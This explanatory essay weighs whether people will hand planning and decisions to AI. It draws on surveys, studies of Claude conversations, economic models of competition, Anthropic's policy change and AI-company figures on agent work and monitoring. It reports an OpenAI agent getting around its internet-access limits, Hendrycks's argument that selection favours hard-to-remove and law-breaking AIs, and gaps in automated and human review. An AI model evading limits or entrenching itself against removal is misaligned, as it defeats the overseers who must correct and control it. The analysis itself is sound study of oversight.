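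But people explicitly asked for review, approval, a veto or the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers. Perhaps most people assumed they could say no, as they would with a travel agent, or perhaps they didn't much mind. The answers don't show which. They also leave out people who wanted no AI involvement at all, because those people weren't asked this question.

Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted the AI to do. Other things being equal, each extra point of trust in the AI went with an extra 0.47 points on the scale from 0 to 4. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do 0.16 points more, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with a drop of only 0.08 points. With the same adjustments, concern about privacy made no detectable difference, and neither did the belief that a task affected one's long-term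 well-being or identity. Objections based on enjoyment and authorship may lead people to trust the AI less, but they don't seem to add much resistance beyond that.

People also weren't willing to pay much to automate a task. The median offer was $10 as a single payment or $5 a month, and nearly three in ten single-payment offers were $0. These low offers are weak evidence that people don't want the service, because many of the tasks are small and free chatbots already help with some of them.

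The participants were unusually friendly to AI. Nearly 62% had a positive attitude to it, and 54% used language models at least daily. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so a more representative sample would probably want to hand over less. The participants were also answering about an imagined AI, and people may change their minds after a real one makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong hotel.

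### What people do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people ask of a real AI, using 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers had AI models read and grade the conversations to protect users' privacy.

They looked for conversations in which users left moral judgements to Claude (for example, by asking it whether they were good people), conversations in which users left personal decisions or actions to it, and conversations that might give users false beliefs. They rated each of the three as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Regularly asking Claude what to do about significant decisions counted as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe.

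Severe cases of each kind were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In many of these conversations, the user seemed to want Claude to take over. Some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. They often replied with something like "perfect" and came back for the next message. A few asked Claude about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

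Some users came to regret following Claude's advice. In about one conversation in 5,500, users showed signs of having acted against their own values on that advice. One group had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. But ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had already acted against their values. So people seem to like having decisions made for them until it goes wrong. The researchers suggest that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which is close to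 premise 3a. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, although this might be due to a change in who used Claude or who left ratings.

These figures are rough. Over 95% of the model's grades came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude for a decision then asked friends too. And they chose not to count low-stakes or technical help, so the figures leave out a programmer who lets Claude design a whole program, even though she has handed over a great deal of planning.

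People in the survey are least willing to give an AI their emotional lives, yet in Claude's records they most often give up their judgement in conversations about relationships. These may be different people. Someone who would never discuss her marriage with an AI lowers the average willingness in the survey but doesn't appear in Claude's records. Even so, a general reluctance to let AI into personal matters evidently doesn't stop some people from giving it a great deal of influence over them.

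### How much this says about superintelligent AI

People's answers partly reflect the obvious mistakes that today's AI makes. If trust makes people want AI to do more, a more capable AI should be more popular. Average trust in Wheeler and colleagues' survey was 3.02. If trust rose to the maximum of 5, assuming the scale starts at 1, the average wish would rise by 1.98 × 0.47 = 0.9 points, from 2.1 to 3.0, or from "a moderate amount" to "a lot". Even with complete trust, the average person would want to keep some of the task. This rough estimate assumes that trust causes the wish, but people who like AI might simply give high answers to both questions.

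Survey answers about today's AI are also about delegation. Someone who lets an AI book her flight can cancel the flight and stop using the AI, so her choice doesn't show whether she would want an AI whose decisions she couldn't reverse. Wanting an AI to do all of a task also doesn't imply wanting it to choose one's aims, because most of the tasks already had an aim. The evidence therefore supports fairly well a modest version of premise 3a, in which people want AI to carry out their plans and choose the means. It gives much less support to the version in which they want a handover, and there is hardly any evidence about the motives Dai described.

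People's wishes may change as they use AI more. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more, which might mean that using it makes them more comfortable, or only that the people who liked the idea tried it first. Companies could also strengthen the wish unintentionally, because they train AI assistants partly on what users approve of, and users approve of conversations in which they give up their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this was already happening, using a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to score responses for being helpful, honest and harmless. They had Claude write 3,600 test conversations meant to tempt an AI into taking over people's decisions, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed. They then generated up to 32 responses to each and used the scoring model to pick the best. The AI took over about as often in the highest-scoring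 responses as in the others. At least in this test, then, the scoring model neither encouraged nor discouraged Claude from making people's decisions for them.

Finally, people's preferences vary widely around the average. Gwern expects some people to choose AI that acts by itself whatever the rest prefer. In 15% of the survey answers, people already wanted an AI to do the entire task, while in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. A superintelligent AI would probably lead more people to want it to do the entire task, but not necessarily everyone. If nobody were competing, the rest could go on planning for themselves.

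## Would competition force reluctant people to hand over?

Suppose the shipping company's board wants to keep planning its own routes. According to premise 3b, competition will penalise the company once its rivals let AI plan for them. People may slow down every process they take part in, and companies may have to pay for checks that mostly protect others. Companies that hand over their planning may also grow faster than those that don't.

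### People as the slowest step

Gwern's economic case for AI that acts by itself relies on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If people take a share *h* of the original time, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose planning a voyage used to take ten hours, and the manager spent one of those hours reading and approving the plan, so *h* is 0.1. An AI that does the other nine hours of work ten times faster needs 54 minutes. With the manager's hour, the company plans a voyage in 114 minutes, 5.3 times faster than before. A rival that skips the approval needs only the 54 minutes, so it is 11 times faster than before.

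| How much faster AI does its part | Overall gain with the manager | Overall gain without her |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 9 times | 111 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,111 times |

However fast the AI becomes, a company that keeps the manager's hour can never plan more than ten times faster than it used to. With the slowest AI in the table, her approval makes the company about half as fast as its rival. With an AI that works 100 times faster, it makes the company 12 times slower than its rival, although she does her job exactly as well as before. (The rival here checks nothing at all. If it had the AI do the manager's checking too, at the same speed as the rest, the last column would read 10, 100 and 1,000.)

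Gwern concludes that a company might replace its people with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper. If cargo owners book with whoever quotes first, a shipping line whose AI quotes in a second can win their business even if its routes are mediocre. So competition could push companies to hand planning over to AI while it still does well only on what customers reward, such as speed.

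In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply a similar idea to whole societies. They think AI will likely bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people still think at their usual speed. They compare this to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within a day. Institutions also add delays. American regulators held a key meeting about one COVID vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out, possibly because they must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A country whose rivals moved faster would be tempted to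 cut steps like these, even though Kennedy's remark suggests that some slow steps are worth keeping.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If managers approve some plans while the AI prepares others, twelve managers can keep up with an AI that works 100 times faster. Each plan still takes more than an hour, but the company produces as many plans as its rival. However, it has to pay twelve managers whom its rival doesn't employ. Extra managers don't help when each decision depends on the result of the last one, or when an opponent reacts within seconds, as in financial trading.

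The company could also have one manager check one plan in ten. She would then spend six minutes per plan on average, and the company would plan about 53 times faster than before, nearly half of its rival's gain. The bottleneck therefore gives companies a strong reason to check less, but a weaker reason to stop checking altogether.

Planning may also be only a small part of the time a job takes. If the voyage from Rotterdam to Singapore takes 20 days, waiting an hour for approval lengthens delivery by 0.2%, and hardly any customer would mind. In that case *h* is tiny, because customers care about the total delivery time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. People who plan the work of ships, farms or hospitals may be able to keep approving AI's plans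 long after people who compete over software have had to stop.

### Who pays for mistakes

Even when there is plenty of time for a review, somebody has to pay for it. Let *d* be the cost of reviewing one decision, *q* the chance that the AI has made a serious mistake, *c* the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch, and *L* the company's own loss from a mistake that nobody catches. On average a review saves the company *q* × *c* × *L*, so a company that cares only about profit stops reviewing when:

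d > q × c × L

Suppose a review costs $10, the AI makes a serious mistake in one decision in 1,000, reviewers catch half of these mistakes, and each missed mistake costs the company $10,000. A review then saves the company 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5 on average, which is less than it costs. But suppose each missed mistake also does $90,000 of damage to other people, for example by spilling oil on their coast. Counting that damage, a review prevents $50 of losses on average. The company therefore loses $5 on each review, while everyone combined, including the company, gains $40.

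A monopoly that keeps reviewing on principle could accept losing the $5, but a company that keeps reviewing after its rivals have stopped has to charge more than they do or earn less.

As AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and reviews become less useful. With these numbers, the company stops reviewing once the AI makes fewer than one serious mistake in 500 decisions. For society as a whole, reviews are worth paying for until the rate falls below one in 5,000. So dropping reviews can eventually be the right decision, but the company drops them too early.

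In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a story, which he calls speculative, of how this might happen. To save money, companies stop checking the AI's work after months or years in which it has needed no correction. A company whose AI has been writing good advertisements from detailed instructions finds it easier to ask for a new campaign based on what has worked before. To carry out such vague requests, the AI may need access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

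A year without corrections is weaker evidence of an AI's reliability than it seems. An AI that makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions, on average, has about a 61% chance of making none in a year of 500 decisions, which would give the company a perfect record to judge it by.

Reviewers may also catch fewer mistakes as AI surpasses them. Hendrycks accepts that a varied group often makes better decisions than a single expert, but he thinks adding people to a group of far superior AIs would eventually be like adding toddlers to a jury. If reviewers caught only one mistake in 20, a $10 review would prevent just $5 of losses, even counting the damage to others. The review would then not be worth paying for, even though the AI's mistakes would still do nearly $100 of damage per decision.

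Laws can change the company's calculation by making it pay for damage to others. In the example, it would start reviewing again if each mistake cost it more than $20,000, so courts would have to charge it for only a little over a ninth of the outside damage. This works only if someone can trace the damage to the company and the company can pay. A company worth $1 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $1 million one, since either would bankrupt it.

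Customers could have the same effect as courts. If cargo owners paid an extra $6 for each decision that a person had reviewed, the company would make $1 more per decision by reviewing it. But the owners would need some way to tell a real review from a formality, because a manager who approves everything in a few seconds produces the same paperwork as one who reads each decision.

### Growth and market share

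Even if nearly every company refuses to hand over its planning, the few that agree could end up with most of the market. Suppose they start with 1% of it and grow 20% a year, while the others grow 10%. For each dollar of business that the others have, the companies that hand over start with 1/99 of a dollar, and this amount grows by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each year. They reach half the market when it gets to one dollar, which takes:

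ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53 years

If handing over let them grow 100% a year instead, it would take only about 8 years. A small advantage would leave decades to notice the trend and pass laws about it, but a large one might be decisive before governments agreed on what was happening.

In this model no company ever changes its mind, but real companies copy successful rivals. If 5% of the reluctant companies' business also switched to AI planning each year, with growth rates still at 20% and 10%, AI-planned companies would have half the market in less than ten years rather than 53. If real markets work like this, most of the pressure on the shipping company's board would come from seeing other boards give in, and little from the threat of bankruptcy.

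MacAskill and Moorhouse describe both processes in races between countries. If a technology speeds up growth but is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety gain power, and more careful countries may lower their standards to keep up. They also think people might voluntarily hand influence to more competent AI a little at a time, which other researchers call gradual disempowerment. They think competition might ensure this happens whether or not it leaves people better off. They don't think competition is bad in general, because it has historically lowered prices and rewarded useful ideas.

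A head start can also matter, even if everyone would eventually grow in the same way. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, the size of an economy after *t* years is e^(t²), so its growth keeps accelerating. An economy one year ahead of another on this path is e³ (about 20) times as large when the trailing economy is at *t* = 1, and e⁵ (about 150) times as large when it is at *t* = 2. These numbers are far more extreme than anything in economic history, but under any kind of accelerating growth, a board that plans to hand over next year has a reason to do it this year.

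Hendrycks applies selection to the AIs as well as to the companies that use them. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he argues that natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He expects AI to meet all three conditions, because companies will use many different AIs, developers will base new ones on old ones, and the more successful ones will spread.

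The features that help an AI spread may not be ones that people want. Hendrycks compares an AI that is simple to switch off with one that a company has built so deeply into its daily work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The company is more likely to get rid of the first, so over time more of the AIs still running will be hard to remove. An AI that will break the law when it expects not to get caught also has more options than one that never breaks it, and will sometimes make more money. If this is right, companies that mean only to delegate may end up handing over, because they tend to replace the AIs they could easily take tasks back from.

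Hendrycks finds some support for this in the history of AI. Programmers used to write rules they could read and explain. Developers now train systems that learn in ways the developers only partly understand, and he blames competition for the change. But even a developer with no rivals would want better results, so this history is better evidence that people will give up some understanding for performance than that competition made them do it.

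*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern's website, also raises a serious objection to treating companies like organisms. It argues that companies hardly evolve, because they can't reproduce. Companies differ and some fail, but a new division of an excellent company may have none of its parent's strengths. Large differences in efficiency between companies therefore last a long time. This undermines the selection model's assumption that whatever makes a company grow 20% this year will still do so in 53 years.

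AI would weaken this objection, though, because people can copy software exactly. A shipping line that owed its success to an AI planner could put the same planner in a hundred new offices, which it could never do with a brilliant manager. Its rivals might be able to buy the planner too. If they did, no line that used it would pull far ahead of another that did, but all of them would pull ahead of a line that refused.

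Unreliable AI would weaken the pressure in another way. Suppose a company using AI grows 20% a year for nine years, then loses half its business in the tenth because the AI makes a mistake. It ends the decade at 2.58 times its original size, almost the same as a cautious company that grew 10% every year and ends at 2.59 times. But after nine years, the company with the AI was more than five times its original size, while the cautious one was less than two and a half times. The cautious company's board might well have given in by then, shortly before the mistake erased the other company's lead.

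Reluctant companies can also fall behind without failing. In the first version of the model, they still grow 10% a year, and they can carry on for as long as their owners accept a shrinking share of a growing market. They are at greater risk if the market stops growing or investors move their money to the faster companies. A country may not be able to accept second place if its rival has the stronger army.

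Competition affects people's aims differently from their plans. Stating an aim once a year takes almost no time, so the shipping company would save little time by letting AI choose its aims. But if the company keeps serving the small island port at a loss, it will grow more slowly than a line that doesn't, whether people or AI plan the routes. Even if the directors keep the right to choose the company's aims, competition could leave them only one choice that keeps the company in business.

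### Rules for everyone

These pressures all exist only if at least one rival hands over. If every shipping line had to get a person's approval for each voyage, none would lose business by doing so. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop natural selection from shaping AI, although he thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

Each company would still be tempted to cheat. In the earlier example, a company gains $5 each time it skips a review. If inspectors catch one skipped review in 100, the fine has to be more than $500 to deter it. Rivals would also have to agree on rules first, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help. Two companies might be unwilling to tell each other what they could afford, but they could tell AI negotiators that would report only the final agreement and delete everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine AI enforcing treaties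 between countries. But if the countries couldn't switch off the enforcer, they would have given AI control of something important to avoid handing over the rest.

### The pledge that Anthropic changed

Anthropic has said publicly that it faces this kind of pressure. In a policy first published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic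 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

An appendix to the policy ties Anthropic's remaining promises to the position of its competitors. The first promise applies if Anthropic alone has, or is about to have, a model that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when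 competitive pressure would be greatest.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to slow government action and to tests that often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

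The original pledge was also weaker than it seemed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, and that the second allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones. They say the main change is that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards unless its competitors fell short, and now promises weaker ones unless its competitors do better or it has a clear lead. It has kept the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund think honesty about this is better than a pledge the company wouldn't have kept, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, continuing a race to the bottom.

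The pledge concerned building AI rather than letting it plan, so it isn't evidence for the bottleneck. But Anthropic's decision to drop it supports the claim that competition can change the behaviour of people who would prefer to be cautious. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the prospect of being overtaken was enough to change its policy. A company that benefits from dropping a promise has a motive to blame its rivals. However, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

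Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone for a while, postponing the training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a substantial delay when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. The rise is hard to interpret. Investors may have been rewarding the company's caution, but rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

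In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also reward caution. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. If he is right, the models above are wrong to treat caution only as a disadvantage. He has an interest in believing this, since his company's strategy depends on it. Delaying one model is also much easier than keeping people in charge of planning, because the delay shortens a company's lead by six weeks once, whereas a company whose managers approve every plan falls further behind each time its rivals' AI gets faster.

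## How far has handover gone already?

In a few narrow fields, such as chess and share trading, machines have matched or beaten human judgement for years, so we can see what people did next. The companies that build AI are now going through something similar with a much broader range of work, and they publish some figures about it.

### Chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov at *advanced chess*, in which both players can consult a chess program during the game. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but when each of them had a program they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, although some other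 teams included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the programs to examine the right positions deeply.

The partnership between chess players and programs didn't stay useful for long. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, by his account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

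A person who works with a program improves the team only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds. Suppose the program makes two serious mistakes per game, and its human partner catches 30% of them but adds one of her own every five games. She removes 0.6 mistakes per game and adds 0.2, so the team is better with her. If a new program makes only one serious mistake every ten games, she removes 0.03 per game and still adds 0.2. She now makes the team worse, although she is as skilled and careful as before. She could avoid this by never overruling the program, but then she would contribute nothing.

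Chess suggests that a period when people and machines do best together may be temporary. But chess is an unusually simple case, because the rules fix the aim and everyone soon finds out who won. Chess players have also kept the ability to plan without programs, which most tournaments ban.

### Trading

In high-frequency trading, people choose a strategy and set limits before the market opens, and software then buys and sells within fractions of a second. The traders have delegated both the choice of each trade and its execution. Gwern argues that no profitable firm could involve many people in this process, so when something goes wrong, losses may mount before people understand the problem. His example is Knight Capital, once one of the largest traders of American shares.

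On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital started using new software to route its orders, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Orders that reached this server triggered an old function, unused for years, which kept buying and selling without tracking whether the orders had already been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

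The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, later found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as warnings, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading.

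Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system, but they couldn't work out quickly enough what to stop. A limit built into the software would have reacted much faster. When machines act this fast, machines also have to do some of the checking. People can still set the limits in advance, when they have time to think. Such limits work for trading because a firm can express much of the danger as a number, such as the value of the shares it holds. A limit that stops an AI from giving a company a bad strategy would be harder to write.

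### When people and AI work together

Beyond chess teams and trading firms, researchers have compared people, AI and combinations of the two on many kinds of tasks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone.

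The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people helped by the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds from pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. If that's right, combinations will become less useful for making decisions as AI overtakes people at more tasks. However, the AI in these experiments was much weaker than the AI of 2026, and the combinations did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

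Gwern writes that human error now causes most airline accidents, and that it's unclear whether having a pilot makes a flight safer. But accident records can't settle this, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot corrected the autopilot.

Giving AI more independence doesn't always improve results either. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which businesses along a supply chain order stock from one another. Overall, the agents' independence was only weakly linked to costs. Businesses near the factory did better with more independent agents, while those near the customer did worse. Real supply chains might behave differently. Companies have already begun to delegate supply-chain work to AI. Trumpler and colleagues mention that Walmart uses AI from Pactum to automate many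 of its negotiations with suppliers.

### How much work AI does at AI companies

AI companies have probably gone further than anyone else in letting AI do complicated work. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected what these companies have published about doing this. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the continuing delegation of AI research and development to AI agents, including work that a company could still take back, so the term is broader than "handover". They divide handoff into carrying out work, reviewing it, and making decisions.

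Almost all the figures come from the companies themselves, which decide what to measure and what to publish. The figures also measure quite different things:

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% | Share of the code added to its codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 26% | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic | About 80% | Share of Claude sessions taken up by waiting for a person |
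| OpenAI | 5.7 | Days of agent work for each day of human work in research |

A person can decide what a program should do without writing any of its code, so the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how many of those decisions people have handed over.

The 26% figure comes closer to measuring who is in charge. It uses a scale from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and found that Claude had not reached level 5 in any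 area of research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

Sources disagree about what OpenAI's figure of 5.7 measures. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues describe the later figure of 5.7 in the same way, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes it as the amount each researcher used per calendar day, including weekends. If Infobae is right, someone who works five days a week would use about eight days of agent work for each of her own (5.7 × 7/5), and the increase since August would be even larger. Either way, running agents for longer doesn't necessarily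 produce more research, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The figure includes time that agents spend testing bad ideas.

A better test is whether research itself has sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. Most of that came from AI helping researchers, because AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

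Delegation has also spread beyond research. OpenAI reports in *How agents are transforming work* that the average lawyer or recruiter on its staff now generates over 85% of their AI output with Codex, its AI agent. So when these employees use AI, they mostly use an agent instead of a chatbot, but the figure doesn't measure how much of their total work Codex does.

### How often people still have to help

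OpenAI's records of individual tasks suggest that people still do more than give orders, although these figures could suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once.

In November, the company published an update, also called *Research acceleration*, which measured how often agents succeeded without help:

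| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figure was a share of successful tasks, while these are success rates, so you can't calculate one from the other. But both imply that agents usually couldn't do a day's work alone, even though they were improving fast. They may have improved less than the success rates suggest, because Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learned to give agents only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

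The rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so researchers can't rely on an agent to ask for help when it needs it.

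Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so a session could finish up to five times faster if nobody ever had to reply. The waiting may reduce the total amount of work by much less, because a researcher can run several sessions at once. If she has five, and each is idle 80% of the time, then on average one is working at any given moment. At OpenAI, about two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time during their busiest periods, according to Infobae. The delay to each task still gives a company a reason to let agents continue without asking.

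### Who checks the work

Of the five things, only carrying out work has moved to AI further than checking has. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic examines every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it is carried out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month. A second system reviews transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 of them for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

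Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate what share of transcripts people review. The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. People therefore review between one in a million and one in two million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding work go to a person. The two companies count different records and describe different systems, so these estimates don't show that OpenAI is much more careful.

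Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, but their detailed discussion makes clear that this figure covers only dedicated safety review. It excludes the checking a researcher does when she reads her agent's code, finds a mistake and sends it back, which is probably much more common.

Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts can be enough. Suppose one transcript in a million contained something seriously wrong, which would make 50 to 100 cases a week. People with time to read 50 transcripts could see at least half of those cases if the automated systems ranked them first. If the systems missed them, the reviewers would read only false alarms. Human review therefore depends heavily on the quality of the automated checks. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo has tested automated monitors from both companies by planting problems,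 but no one has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

People would struggle to read everything AI agents write even if companies hired many more reviewers. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, the agents produced 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read it all. This may not matter in mathematics, since a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but there is no equivalent way to check whether a company's research plan is wise.

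Even people who read an agent's work may not understand it. Anthropic has reported that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues). In such cases a person still approves the change, but their approval is a much weaker check.

People can also be slow to act after noticing a problem, as they were at Knight Capital. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, and the agent could have done more damage in the meantime.

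### Who chooses plans and aims

Pistillo and colleagues call decision-making the least advanced part of the process, and write that people still set the overall direction of research and control the most consequential go/no-go decisions. This fits the evidence better than the claim in their summary that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions to AI, including safety assessments and decisions about deployment. They infer that claim from the 26% of work that Claude leads, but when Claude leads a task, a person has usually decided that the task is worth doing and still has to approve the result.

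But a person who makes a general request leaves many smaller choices to the AI. Pistillo and colleagues mention an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful contribution was choosing the direction. So AI has begun to choose plans, at least within a single project. Moving from level 3 to level 4 on Anthropic's scale also hands more of these choices to the AI, since the person no longer directs each large step.

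Choosing between projects seems to have changed much less. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is limited evidence, because an agent needs far fewer words to recommend cancelling a project than to write a program. OpenAI's interviews with researchers are more informative. According to Infobae, the researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with important insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with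 all the ideas they named.

These accounts rely on memory, and people may misremember where an idea came from or want the credit for it. On the other hand, employees of a company that sells AI have some reason to exaggerate what it can do. One of the researchers told OpenAI that they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas much longer.

Officially, people have handed AI very little authority to approve irreversible steps. OpenAI wrote in September that people decide whether to expand, pause or release its systems. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but hasn't said which decisions. Automated monitors already authorise a vast number of smaller actions, though, and some could be hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a set of results.

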